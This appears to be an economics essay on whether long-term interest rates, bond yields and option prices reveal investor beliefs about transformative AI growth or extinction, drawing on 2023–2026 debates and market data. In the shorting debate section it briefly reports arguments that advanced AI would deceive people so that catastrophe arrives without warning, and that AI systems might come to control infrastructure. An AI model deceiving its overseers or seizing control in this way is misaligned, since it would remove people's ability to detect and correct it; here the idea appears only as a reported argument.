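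But Auclert and colleagues distinguish between inequality in wages and a shift from wages to profits. If wages become more unequal, savers want more assets and interest rates fall. If businesses become more profitable, their shares are worth more, so the supply of assets grows and interest rates rise. In the past, a fall in workers' share of income has also reduced demand for assets. AI that moved income from wages to profits could therefore raise rates. Caballero's mechanism works only if the owners' desire to save grows faster than the value of their assets.

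So far, the new wealth has mostly encouraged spending. The S&P 500 rose by 80% between November 2022 and late July 2026. McKay estimates that people spend about three cents a year of each extra dollar of stock wealth, which would add 0.5% to 1% of GDP to annual consumption (quoted in Horwich). This spending pushes rates up for now, which fits the boom phase of Caballero's model, but the same would happen if the later fall never came.

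### Disasters that people survive

The risk of a disaster that leaves people alive but poor lowers yields, provided that bonds still pay, whereas the risk of extinction raises them. Robert Barro, Xavier Gabaix and other economists have used rare disasters of the first kind to explain low interest rates and high returns on shares, and Andrews and Farboodi contrast these economists' models with the case of extinction.

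The Ramsey rule can include this possibility. Suppose that each year there is a probability p of a disaster that permanently destroys a fraction b of everyone's consumption. An extra unit of consumption is then worth (1 − b)^(−γ) times as much as it would have been without the disaster. Averaging over the two outcomes, and ignoring other uncertainty, gives

r = ρ + γμ − ln(1 + p[(1 − b)^(−γ) − 1])

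The next table shows how much a 1% annual chance of each event would change the real interest rate, in percentage points.

| Event with a 1% chance each year | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption falls by a quarter | −0.3 | −0.8 | −2.1 |
| Consumption falls by half | −1.0 | −3.0 | −14.0 |
| Extinction | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

The effects of the two kinds of disaster on bond yields can cancel out. If γ is 1 and investors see a 1% annual chance of extinction and another 1% chance that consumption will halve, yields would be the same as if they saw no risk, despite the combined 2% annual risk of catastrophe. With γ at 2, yields would be about two percentage points lower.

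The calculation assumes that the government pays its debts in full after the disaster. If γ is 1, a disaster that halves consumption has no effect on yields when the government pays half of what it owes, and raises them when it pays less. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, argues that the premium investors pay for the safety of US debt has already eroded. When researchers use "existential risk" to include a permanent loss of human control, its effect on yields also depends on whether anyone would still honour a bond.

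This mechanism is also almost too flexible, because the effect of the same 1% probability ranges from 0.3 to 14 points depending on the disaster. An economist can therefore explain nearly any level of yields by choosing a suitable disaster, so the explanation has to be checked against another price. Put options, which pay out when share prices fall below an agreed level, should become more expensive if investors fear a disaster they would survive, but not if they fear only extinction. Shares in AI companies are a less useful check because they might do well in a disaster caused by AI, a possibility the economist Andrew Chen has explored.

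### Safer government debt

Lustig's doubts about US debt lead to another possible explanation. If investors worry that the government will default or let inflation erode its debts, part of the yield on its bonds compensates them for that risk. AI could reduce the risk by making the government richer. Lustig, Kung and Paron made this argument in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* in April 2026 and followed it with a working paper in May.

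The government repays its debt from primary surpluses, meaning tax revenue minus all spending except interest. Faster growth raises tax revenue, partly because higher incomes push people into higher tax brackets, but it barely changes spending. Medicare and Medicaid costs depend mainly on the number of elderly people. Social Security pensions are tied to wages until a person retires, and only to consumer prices afterwards.

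Lustig and colleagues take their figures from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget forecasts for Congress. By its rules of thumb, if productivity grows 0.1 percentage points more slowly each year for a decade, tax revenue falls by $572 billion and mandatory spending falls by only $43 billion. Reversing the calculation, they estimate that an extra 0.1 points of annual growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, which Blockworks' *The AI bull case for bonds* puts at 4.2% of the debt's market value. Half a point would raise it by $6.5 trillion and keep the debt near 124% of GDP in 2055, compared with 172% in the CBO's baseline. (The April post gives two different figures for how far yields would fall, so the change in the value of the debt is a safer measure of the effect.)

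These gains already allow for higher real interest rates. Lustig and colleagues assume that in the long run real rates rise about as much as productivity growth does. If rates did not rise, the gains would be $2.5 trillion and $13.3 trillion, so higher rates cancel about half of the gains. In this account, the Ramsey rule still holds and the true risk-free rate rises. Government bond yields can still fall because investors expect less inflation, demand a smaller term premium and pay more for an asset that is safe and easy to sell.

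The argument works best if AI raises growth only modestly. The CBO's 2026 baseline already attributes about a tenth of a percentage point of growth to AI, according to the German state bank KfW (2026). If growth rose from 2% to 30% a year, the Ramsey rule would add 28 points to real rates with γ at 1, and 14 points even with γ at 0.5. Safer debt could not offset an increase that large, because compensation for fiscal risk is only part of a yield of a few percent.

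Congress could also give the extra revenue away in tax cuts. Lustig and colleagues point out that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years. The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, warns that governments generally tax capital more lightly than labour, so if AI shifts income from workers to owners, revenue could fall even as the economy grows (Fortune, 2026). Economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve estimate that AI could reduce deficits by $2.2 trillion by 2036, but that disruption from AI could erase more than half of that reduction (Bove, 2026).

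Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, combine faster productivity growth with different amounts of inequality and job loss. Even in their most severe scenario, where many workers lose their jobs permanently and income shifts almost entirely to capital owners, federal debt reaches about 126% of GDP in 2056, compared with a baseline of 175%, according to Columbia Gorge News.

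It is unclear whether bond traders have this benefit in mind. If they do, good news about AI should make it cheaper to insure against a US default. Andrews and Farboodi looked at credit default swaps, the contracts that provide this insurance, and found no strong pattern around AI model releases. They also found that the gap between corporate and government bond yields did not widen after good news about AI progress, though it should have if only government debt had become safer. They caution that the same news may have made companies' debt safer too, which would hide the effect.

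PIMCO estimates that a falling term premium accounts for around half of the decline in long-term yields at AI releases, which offers some support for the fiscal explanation. But the term premium can also fall because worried households want safe assets, so the estimate does not distinguish Lustig's explanation from Maresca's.

### Growth through new goods

All the explanations so far assume that an extra dollar is worth less to people once they become much richer. That may be wrong if AI gives them new things to spend it on. In an argument published by Marginal Revolution in January 2025, the writer Nicholas Decker said that growth can bring better products as well as more of the same ones. If televisions cost the same but become far better, a dollar will buy more enjoyment in the future than it does now, which gives people a reason to save more.

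In 1900, even a very rich person who could afford a tenth carriage could not buy an antibiotic. If she had known that antibiotics were coming, she might have saved for them. People could likewise save more if they expected AI to lead to new treatments, such as ones that slowed ageing.

A small change to the Ramsey rule shows what this argument requires. Suppose people divide their spending equally among all available goods, and that the value of an extra unit of each good falls as they consume more of it, but doesn't depend on how much they have of the others. If total consumption grows at rate g and the number of goods at rate n, consumption of each good grows at g − n. The interest rate, ignoring uncertainty and extinction, is then

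r = ρ + γ(g − n)

If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 30% gives an interest rate of 31% when no new goods appear. The rate is 16% if the number of goods grows by 15% a year, and 1% if it grows by 30%. The economists Paul Scanlon and Philip Trammell have developed fuller models in which a growing variety of goods has this kind of effect.

New goods would therefore have to arrive about as fast as the economy grows, and they would have to satisfy new wants. A slightly better television mostly replaces the old one, so it does little to keep the value of money high. Past growth brought many new goods, including cars, antibiotics and computers, but Chow and colleagues still found higher real rates where expected growth was higher, so new goods have not normally been enough to cancel the effect of growth. For rates to stay flat during an AI boom, new goods would have to make up a much larger share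 of the growth from AI than they did of the growth from earlier technologies.

New and better goods also make the real interest rate harder to measure. Marginal Revolution's *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?* (2023) predicts that some prices, perhaps for tutoring and medical diagnosis, will fall a lot while others will not, and that only some people will use the cheaper services. Different people will then face different inflation rates. TIPS payments follow a single consumer price index, which may not reflect what a dollar is worth to any particular saver.

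### Investment demand

Companies that borrow to build data centres and power stations push interest rates up, because they compete for savings with governments and home buyers. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks human-level AI could plausibly raise investment by 5% of US GDP or more over a relatively short period, and that savings would probably not keep up.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent about $200 billion on capital investment in 2024, and Horwich reports projections approaching $1 trillion by 2027. McKay compares this with total US private investment of about $5.5 trillion. Goldman Sachs expects worldwide capital spending on AI to total $7.6 trillion over five years, which a Reuters columnist cites as a possible reason for higher yields.

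But total private investment in the United States has stayed roughly constant as a share of GDP since 2018, because housing investment has fallen while AI investment has grown. High interest rates discourage home building, and data centres compete with it for materials and funds. McKay and his colleague Cristina Arellano conclude that AI pushes rates up, but that other changes in the economy are largely offsetting this for now. If home building recovered while AI investment kept growing, the upward pressure on rates would be much greater.

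Investors disagree about how much AI borrowing contributed to the rise in yields during 2026. Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) attributes part of the rise to the wave of new bonds. PIMCO calls that explanation overstated and points to changing expectations about Federal Reserve policy. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) notes that AI companies' bonds compete most directly with government bonds when investors consider the two almost equally safe. Since autumn 2025, yields on many of these companies' bonds have moved further above government yields, so the competition has probably weakened.

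Good news about AI can even reduce investment for a time. Companies that expect much better chips in two years may postpone data centres they could not easily convert later, and interest rates may fall while they wait. Andrews and Farboodi mention this as a way to reconcile the investment argument with the fall in yields around AI releases. It is hard to reconcile with how much some companies are already spending, though it may be a better description of businesses that use AI than of those that build it.

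Investment demand makes it harder to infer beliefs about transformative AI from interest rates. Companies will borrow to build data centres if they expect ordinary profits, and that borrowing will raise yields even if nobody expects growth of 30% a year or extinction. It could also hide a fall in yields caused by workers or wealthy owners saving more.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

Several of these mechanisms may operate at once, and the yield reflects only their combined effect. Most of them concern growth and do not change how extinction risk affects bond prices. They could still hide investors' fear of extinction by lowering yields while that fear raises them. Economists therefore need to look at other prices as well to tell the explanations apart.

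| Mechanism | Effect on real yields | Other price to check |
|---|---|---|
| Workers fear for their wages and can hold only safe assets | Down, slightly at long maturities | Shares become cheap relative to the profits investors expect |
| Households race to own capital | Up, by 7 to 13 points at one year | The productive return on capital falls while interest rates rise |
| Wealthy owners save more | Up during the boom, down afterwards | Forward rates for the distant future fall below those for the near future |
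| A disaster that people survive, with bonds still paying | Down | Put options on share indices become more expensive |
| Extinction | Up | No claim on the event itself has any value, but bonds with later payments become cheaper |
| Growth makes government debt safer | Down, if the lower risk outweighs the rise in the risk-free rate | Insurance against a US default becomes cheaper |
| New goods keep money valuable | Flat or down | No single price isolates this, but long-lived assets of all kinds become more expensive |
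| Companies borrow to invest in AI | Up | Yields on AI companies' bonds rise relative to government yields |

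## Why traders who believe in the risk may not move prices

All of these explanations assume that investors act on their beliefs about AI. Such a belief can affect a bond's price in two ways. People who hold it may save less, as in the Ramsey rule, or bet that other investors will come to share it. Either way, they need money to act with and a reward that arrives while they can still use it.

### Payments that come too late

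A trader who correctly expects AI to kill everyone in 2035 cannot benefit from a claim that pays only after extinction. She has to get the money earlier, either by borrowing it or by profiting from a price change that comes early enough for her to spend the gains.

People who believe in the risk gain surprisingly little by borrowing to spend more now, even though they would never repay whatever they still owed when everyone died. The saver from the earlier example, with $100 to divide between two years, saves $47 instead of $50 if she sees a 10% chance that everyone will die before the second year. This change is worth as much to her as an extra 14 cents. At a 50% chance of extinction, adjusting her saving is worth as much as an extra $5.80.

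Private borrowers also pay more interest than the government does, and on most loans they start repaying within weeks. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could reasonably decide that rearranging her finances isn't worth the trouble, and then her fear doesn't affect interest rates.

### Shorting a thirty-year bond

A trader who expects other investors to change their minds can short a long-term bond. She borrows the bond from an owner, sells it, and buys it back later to return it. If the price has fallen, she keeps the difference.

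Zero-coupon bonds, which make a single payment at maturity, are the most sensitive to changes in yield. Suppose one pays $100 of today's purchasing power in thirty years, and the real yield is 2.75%, the level Halperin gave in March 2026. With continuous compounding, the bond costs 100 × e^(−0.0275 × 30), or $43.80. If the yield jumps to 5% the next day, the price drops to 100 × e^(−0.05 × 30), or $22.30. A trader who had shorted the bond would profit from this 49% fall in price.

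But waiting costs the trader money. As long as the yield stays at 2.75%, the bond's price rises by 2.75% a year after inflation as maturity approaches, and she will have to buy it back at the higher price. If the cash from her sale earns 1% a year after inflation, the cost of holding the position, called carry, is the difference of 1.75 percentage points a year. The table shows her gain or loss as a share of what she received for the bond.

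| Years she waits | If the yield then jumps to 5% | If the yield is still 2.75% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +49% | 0% |
| 5 | +40% | −10% |
| 10 | +27% | −21% |
| 15 | +8% | −35% |
| 20 | −16% | −51% |

After about 17 years, the trader earns nothing even if she is right. She can do better by switching to a new thirty-year bond every year, which keeps her position equally sensitive to yields. The 49% gain would then pay for roughly 28 years of carry. But bond owners also charge a fee to lend their bonds. A reader of the 2023 post by Chow and colleagues looked into shorting a fund of long inflation-protected bonds and found fees of 4% to 6.4% a year. A 4% fee on top of the carry would use up the gain in less than nine years.

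She also has to withstand price swings before the bet pays off. Brokers require short sellers to put up collateral, and they demand more when the price moves against them, which is known as a margin call. Suppose she shorts $100,000 of these bonds with $30,000 of her own money as collateral. If the yield falls by one percentage point, the price rises by 35%. She has then lost $35,000, more than she put up, and the broker closes the position, even though she may still turn out to be right about AI.

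Smaller setbacks happen even when yields are rising overall. According to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026), the yield on ordinary thirty-year government bonds rose by almost half a percentage point between the start of 2026 and 23 November, but fell by 0.37 points in the last seven weeks of that period. That fall was enough to raise the price of a thirty-year zero-coupon bond by about 12%. The real yield also fell from 2.63% at the start of the year to 2.43% by late February before recovering, according to ConvexTrade's *30Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* (2026).

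Someone who made this bet when Chow and colleagues proposed it would nevertheless have done well. At the end of 2022, with a real yield of 1.6%, the zero-coupon bond would have cost about $62. Advisor Perspectives' *3% Real TIPS Yields* (2026) reports that the thirty-year real yield had reached 3.05% by mid-July 2026. The same bond would then have cost about $45 after inflation. The short seller would have made this profit even if no investor had changed his mind about AI.

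### Options and AI shares

The buyer of a put option on a share index can lose only the premium she pays for it and never faces a margin call. Options that pay only after a very large fall, known as out-of-the-money puts, are cheap. But they expire, so a buyer who doesn't know when the fall will come has to keep buying new ones.

Whether this makes sense depends on how often an AI disaster would give warning. Suppose a one-year put costs $1 and pays $30 in a crash, and there is a 2% chance of a crash for ordinary reasons. A buyer who also sees a 5% annual chance of an AI disaster expects to get back $2.10 if every such disaster starts with a crash while money is still useful. If none of them does, she expects 60 cents. She breaks even if about 27% of AI disasters give that kind of warning. (The example ignores that a dollar may be worth more to her in a crash than in a normal year.)

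Many people who worry about AI have bought shares in AI companies. This is a bet that AI will be powerful and profitable, and it doesn't depend on believing that AI is dangerous. Buying the shares can still push interest rates up if the buyers sell bonds or borrow to pay for them.

| Position | AI boom | Investors come to fear extinction in time | Extinction without warning | Nothing happens for years |
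|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short long real bonds | Gains as real yields rise | Gains as real yields rise | Nothing to collect | Pays carry and may face margin calls |
| Borrow and spend now | Repays easily if her own income rises | Has enjoyed the money | Has enjoyed the money and never repays the rest | Repays by spending less later |
| Buy put options on shares | Loses the premiums | Gains if shares crash | Nothing to collect | Loses the premiums |
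| Buy AI shares | Gains if these companies keep the profits | Probably loses | Nothing to collect | Depends on ordinary profits |

Only the borrower benefits from a sudden extinction, because she has already had her reward.

### Other people's money

Arbitrage means buying what is too cheap and selling what is too expensive. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) points out that in practice it nearly always needs capital and is usually risky, although textbooks describe it as needing no capital and carrying no risk. A fairly small number of specialists do most arbitrage, using other people's money.

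A fund's clients cannot easily tell a manager who is early from one who is wrong. Suppose a fund shorts long bonds because its manager expects transformative AI. Yields fall, the fund loses 10%, and clients withdraw another 20%. The manager now has to buy back some of the bonds, which pushes their price up further, just when she considers them most overpriced. This is why Shleifer and Vishny conclude that arbitrage can stop working when prices are furthest from their proper value. A manager whose clients judge her every quarter will hesitate to take a position that may take fifteen years to pay off. She has even less reason to bet on extinction, since she would not live to be rewarded for being right.

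Traders who believe in rapid AI progress can quickly be forced to sell when prices move against them, as one hedge fund was in July 2026. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had built his fund, Situational Awareness, to $45 billion by betting on companies that supply memory chips and data centres. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital. With three dollars borrowed for every dollar of capital, a 25% fall in share prices wipes out the capital, and memory-chip shares fell by 30%. Rival traders worked out which shares the fund owned and shorted them, expecting forced sales. Banks demanded more collateral, and the fund sold most of its listed shares to the investment firm Citadel at more than 10% below the market price.

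Aschenbrenner may well have been right about AI. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* notes that some of the shares recovered just after he had to sell. His fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for 2026 at the end of September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026). He was betting on an AI boom, and prices had moved his way for two years. A bet on a disaster that most investors dismiss would be harder to finance.

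Other investors hold long bonds for reasons that have little to do with forecasts. A pension fund that owes payments in 2050 buys bonds that mature in 2050, so that the two match whatever happens to interest rates. Even a pension manager who expected AI to end the world by 2040 would still have to make sure the fund could pay pensions in 2050. In September 2026 the US Treasury tried to buy back up to $6 billion of long bonds, but holders offered too few. The investment adviser David Kotok suspects that they wanted to keep bonds that matched their obligations (Kotok (2026), in *The Scott Bessent Trade*).

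As a rough rule, the probability implied by a price is the average of investors' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. If believers own 1% of the capital and see a 50% chance that money will be worthless in thirty years, and everyone else sees no chance, the average is 0.5%. By the formula used earlier, this adds at most 2 basis points to a thirty-year yield. If believers owned 10% of the capital, it would add at most 17 basis points. Believers can increase their influence by borrowing to make larger bets, but then they can be ruined if prices move against them, as Aschenbrenner nearly was.

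### Whether traders have considered the question

Some readers of the 2023 post raised a more basic objection. One argued that prices only aggregate what traders think. Share prices are informative about companies because analysts spend their careers studying products, markets and managers. If hardly anyone at a trading firm has considered how transformative AI would affect interest rates, low bond yields do not show that traders have judged transformative AI unlikely.

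Defenders of the efficient-market hypothesis reply that an unexploited chance to profit would attract some trader. Not every trader has to think about AI for prices to reflect its risks, just as few buyers of lithium shares in 1954 had to understand hydrogen bombs. One defender added that if trading firms ignore the subject, they may have good reason to think there is no money in it.

This reply is convincing for an AI boom. A firm that correctly foresaw growth of 30% a year could make a fortune by shorting long-term bonds and be able to enjoy the profits, so firms have a strong incentive to investigate the possibility. It is also less neglected than it was in 2023, now that Federal Reserve officials publicly discuss AI and interest rates.

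The commercial incentive to study AI risk is much weaker for extinction, because no firm gets rich by predicting extinction correctly. A firm can profit only by predicting that other investors will become frightened, so it must forecast investors' behavior as well as AI. If it expects them to stay calm until the end, it has no commercial reason to study the danger, and competition will not correct this neglect.

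### "Why are you not short the market?"

Tyler Cowen has argued since 2024 that people who fear AI should be able to profit from their view. In an October 2024 post about a debate at a Berkeley conference (Marginal Revolution, 2024), he wrote that many of the worried participants insisted the end would come as a complete surprise, because advanced AI would deceive people. Cowen replied that they were in effect predicting that no future evidence would persuade any other investor. He asked why they should hold the view so firmly now if twenty more years of evidence and argument would not convince anyone else.

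Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024) lists ten common answers that Cowen calls "first-order wrong", including that nobody knows when the world will end, that amateurs shouldn't short, and that money is useless after the end. He advises spending a small part of one's wealth on puts and continually renewing them. He says this requires only that prices fall at some point once people recognise the danger, not that markets be very efficient. By August 2026, in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he was suggesting $5,000 or $10,000 a year, which someone who turns out to be wrong can regard as a mistaken insurance policy.

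That post replied to the science writer Tom Chivers, who thinks AI will most likely make the economy boom, so shorting would lose money. He thinks AI may also kill everyone, which would make shorting pointless. Cowen answered that most bad scenarios include earlier catastrophes, during which the owner of a put could profit. A critic on Twitter objected that AI systems will already control all infrastructure by the time anyone starts to worry. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), Cowen pointed out that the critic was already worried, and found it odd to assume that nobody else would notice as incidents such as cyberattacks multiplied.

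Cowen is right that a person who expects years of visible trouble should expect others to see it too. But growing fear does not necessarily lower share prices, because much of the evidence that AI is dangerous is also evidence that it is powerful and therefore profitable. Share prices rose strongly between late 2022 and July 2026, while AI became far more capable and warnings about it became regular news. An investor who becomes convinced that extinction will come without warning also has no use for a put. She may sell shares to spend the money, but prices would fall noticeably only if enough wealthy people did the same.

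The blogger Rohit Krishnan was at first closer to Cowen's position, arguing on Strange Loop Canon that people who refuse to bet must believe both that they are right and that they can't convince anyone. He later changed his mind about people who expect no detectable warning before the day everyone dies. He calls their belief unfalsifiable but concedes that they have nothing to bet on. For people with a less extreme view and several million dollars, he suggests asking a bank to design a security that pays out after an AI collapse. The security would be complicated and expensive, and the bank would have to survive the collapse to pay out.

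Cowen also argues that people who expect a sudden end would not consume any less if they bought puts out of savings and died before cashing them in. This is true only of money that would otherwise have sat in an account until the end, not of money they would have spent or given to research that might reduce the danger.

For catastrophes that people survive, most of the objections to shorting fail. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast popular with people concerned about AI, repeated the complaint that nobody knows which shares to short. Cowen answered that the choice of shares would not matter much if the danger threatened the whole economy, and a put on a broad index avoids that choice. He also noted that someone unsure of the date can renew short-dated options, though the premiums add up over a long wait. Money is useful after a disaster that leaves people alive but poor, so someone who expects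 one and has no protection against it should be able to explain why.

Events in February 2026 showed that a frightening idea can move prices before the feared event happens. Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published a story set in 2028 in which AI pushes unemployment above 10% and causes a financial crisis. Software shares fell, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) described that week's dip as perhaps the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. Cowen dismissed the story's economics, according to The Irish Times' *Wall Street's latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026), but a trader who guessed that others would take it seriously could still have profited. However, the story was about lost jobs and spending, which threaten companies' revenue in a way that investors are used to analysing.

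The journalist Matthew Yglesias offers a different answer, which also applies to extinction. People who fear AI believe that it will become enormously powerful and might then kill everyone. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) argues that the first belief matters most for investment. He has heard such people recommend shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, or options that pay if the whole market rises rapidly. He considers the opposite of their position to be that AI is a bubble, and finds it a little embarrassing for them that their portfolios resemble the optimists' so closely.

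This explains why they don't short shares, but not why they would hold long-term bonds. In the standard theory, a boom and a growing fear of extinction both raise real interest rates, so someone who expects either can short long-term bonds without deciding which is more likely. The remaining reasons not to short them are the cost of keeping the position open, the risk of margin calls and the chance that extinction comes before yields rise.

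The economist Robin Hanson has tried to learn about extinction from the prices of smaller disasters. In Overcoming Bias' *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe*, he accepts that markets would not price extinction itself, but asks how likely it could be if investors see almost no chance of an event that destroys 95% of capital. He uses a model by the economists Robert Pindyck and Neng Wang, who inferred investors' beliefs from American financial and economic data for 1947 to 2008. In their model, the probability of at least one shock that destroys more than a fraction L of all capital within T years is

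1 − exp[−λT(1 − L)^α]

where λ is the number of shocks of any size per year and α sets how quickly larger shocks become rarer. Pindyck and Wang estimated λ at 0.734 and α at 23.17. This gives a 57% chance of losing at least 15% of capital at some point in fifty years, but only a 0.0016% chance of losing more than half in two centuries.

The second number depends almost entirely on α. When Hanson replaces it with 6.27, which other economists estimated from historical falls in consumption, the chance of losing half of all capital in two centuries rises to 85%. The chance of losing 95% is still about one in a million. But both calculations assume that the largest disasters follow the same pattern as the small ones, and the average shock in Pindyck and Wang's model destroys 4% of capital. Hanson acknowledges that the method would miss very large disasters that follow a different pattern. Extinction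 caused by AI could be one of these, since it might kill everyone but leave factories intact.

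## What the level of long-term interest rates shows

Long-term real interest rates in the United States rose by almost four percentage points between late 2021 and December 2026. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish began the debate in January 2023, their evidence was that these rates were low, so it matters whether AI caused any of the later rise.

### From below zero to above 3%

Chow and colleagues noted that in autumn 2021 the British government sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. A buyer who holds it to maturity will get back about 30 pence of purchasing power for every pound spent. With impatience at 1% and γ at 1, and ignoring uncertainty, the Ramsey rule gives such a yield only if people expect their consumption to shrink by 3.4% a year for fifty years. Hardly anyone can have expected that. A more likely reason is that pension funds paid high prices for bonds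 long enough to match their obligations. A long-term yield can therefore differ by several percentage points from what growth forecasts would justify.

American yields were also low, though less so. The table shows the real yield on thirty-year US government bonds. The figures up to May 2026 come from *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, a FRED data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The last two come from the Federal Reserve's *Selected Interest Rates* (2026).

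| Period | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 2021, average | −0.20% |
| 2022, average | 0.76% |
| 2023, average | 1.80% |
| 2024, average | 2.15% |
| 2025, average | 2.51% |
| May 2026, average | 2.73% |
| 4 August 2026 | 2.96% |
| 2 December 2026 | 3.28% |

The timing counts against AI as the main cause. The yield's monthly average rose from a low of −0.44% in November 2021 to 1.60% in November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only on the last day of that month. More than half of the total rise therefore came before most investors had given AI much thought, while the Federal Reserve was raising its own interest rate to fight inflation. The yield also hardly moved between January 2025 (2.50%) and January 2026 (2.59%), although AI companies were rapidly increasing their spending on data centres.

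Long-term interest rates began to rise again in 2026. The yield on ordinary thirty-year Treasury bonds rose from 4.63% on 27 February to 5.66% on 5 October, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Rises to 5.480% This Week* (2026). On 2 December it was 5.42%, and the ten-year yield was 5.07%.

In his Mercatus Center interview at the end of March, Halperin said that a thirty-year real yield of 2.75% was "really ruling out that right-tail scenario on a short-time horizon", meaning growth of 30% a year within a decade or two. He thought monetary policy and the fight against inflation had probably caused the yield's rise since the pandemic.

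The yield has risen another half a percentage point since then, but it is still within its historical range. The Treasury sold thirty-year TIPS at a real yield of 3.465% in October 2001 (Enna, 2026, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*), when presumably few buyers were thinking about transformative AI.

### What drove the rise in 2026

David Enna, a financial journalist who follows TIPS auctions, thinks the 2026 rise came mostly from the inflation shock of the war in Iran, with heavier borrowing by governments and companies adding to it. But inflation does not easily explain a rise in real yields, because higher expected inflation alone would raise ordinary yields and leave TIPS yields unchanged. On 24 September, the economist Menzie Chinn compared the two in *Is It Real?* (2026) and showed that most of the increase in ten-year yields since 27 February had appeared in TIPS yields.

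The gap between ordinary and inflation-protected yields roughly measures the inflation investors expect. According to Enna, the thirty-year gap had stayed between about 2.2% and 2.3% for two years, and on 2 December it was 2.14%.

Inflation can still push up real yields if investors expect the central bank to raise rates in response. By 1 December, traders were treating a quarter-point rise by the Federal Reserve on 9 December as certain, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026). But such expectations mainly affect shorter bonds. If investors expect the Federal Reserve to keep its rate one percentage point higher for two years, the ten-year yield should rise by about 0.2 points and the thirty-year yield by only 0.07.

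Between 4 August and 2 December, the ten-year real yield rose by 0.51 percentage points and the thirty-year real yield by 0.32. Together, the two yields imply that the real interest rate for the twenty years after 2036 rose from roughly 3.2% to 3.5%. Monetary policy may explain much of the rise in the ten-year yield, but it is hard to see how it could change interest rates in the 2040s.

Government deficits could be pushing up long-term yields, an explanation the economist Robin Brooks has advocated most insistently. *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (Brooks, 2026) compares how much each part of the US economy saves and invests. A sector that invests more than it saves has to borrow the difference. Brooks finds that the government's net borrowing is large by historical standards, while that of companies is far below its level in the technology boom around 2000. He concludes that investors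 are demanding a fiscal risk premium, a higher yield to compensate them for the growth of public debt.

The gap between ordinary and TIPS yields has been steady, which suggests that these investors don't expect the government to inflate its debts away. If they did, they would demand more on ordinary bonds than on TIPS. They may instead fear a default, or there may be too many bonds for the usual buyers. Timing is also a problem for the deficit explanation, because the US government borrowed enormous sums in 2020 and 2021, when the real yield was below zero. However, the Federal Reserve was then buying a large share of the bonds.

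The Treasury has also been trying to influence these prices. On 19 August it announced that it would double its purchases of its own long-term bonds. According to Enna, thirty-year yields briefly fell by about 9 basis points, though the additional purchases came to only about $2 billion a week.

Many investors blame AI companies' borrowing for higher long-term interest rates. National Mortgage News' *AI is driving up treasury yields* (2026) reported in August that this borrowing had far exceeded Wall Street's forecasts and was straining the market's ability to absorb the debt. Halperin thought such borrowing was probably already raising interest rates. He mentioned a Meta bond issue of about $27 billion, which he understood to be the largest ever by a company with a high credit rating.

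Brooks's figures for total company borrowing are evidence against a large effect, but they don't exclude one, because other companies may be borrowing less while AI companies borrow more. The flat yields of 2025 are stronger evidence against this explanation, because AI companies were already spending heavily that year. But those companies may have paid for more of their early investment out of profits and turned to the bond market later.

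The last candidate is faster growth. The investment strategist Ed Yardeni has long argued that yields rose because the economy, measured in current dollars, grew faster than investors expected. Growth in current dollars includes inflation, so this explanation partly overlaps with Enna's. But if real growth was also stronger than expected, real yields should have risen, as they did.

All these explanations concern an economy much like the present one. Even those that involve AI require only that companies expect data centres to be profitable, or that investors expect growth to be about a percentage point higher.

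### The AI scare of October 2026

On 15 October, the ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points to 5.10% and the thirty-year yield by 10 basis points to 5.43%. New figures had just shown higher inflation than economists expected, which normally pushes yields up. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, attributed the fall to doubts about the AI investment boom.

There were good reasons for such doubts that week. Bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out data centres to AI developers, fell below 80 cents on the dollar. The research firm Gartner estimated that operators of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to cover their costs and earn a healthy return, but would probably receive only $3.6 trillion. Yardeni thinks investors lowered their growth forecasts because lenders might stop financing the boom. He sees this as support for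 his view that growth had driven yields up.

The fall in yields on 15 October fits two other explanations equally well. If borrowing becomes more expensive for AI companies, they will issue fewer bonds and compete less for savings, even if growth forecasts don't change. Frightened investors also tend to sell risky assets and buy government bonds. Under all three explanations, yields would fall when AI investment looks shaky, so the fall is not evidence for one over the others.

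The fall in yields in mid-October may not have had much to do with AI either. Yields had peaked ten days earlier, and the thirty-year yield fell in each of the five weeks up to 6 November, so the fall doesn't need a special explanation. The inflation reports make it surprising that yields fell that day, but bond traders were also reacting to a war, a central bank and a government buying back its own bonds.

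The scare was also about whether data centres would pay for themselves by 2030. An investor could conclude that lenders had overpaid for this generation of data centres and still expect transformative AI in the 2040s. If yields fall when the AI boom looks weaker, they should rise on good news about AI, but Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell around the releases of new models.

### The share sell-off of November 2026

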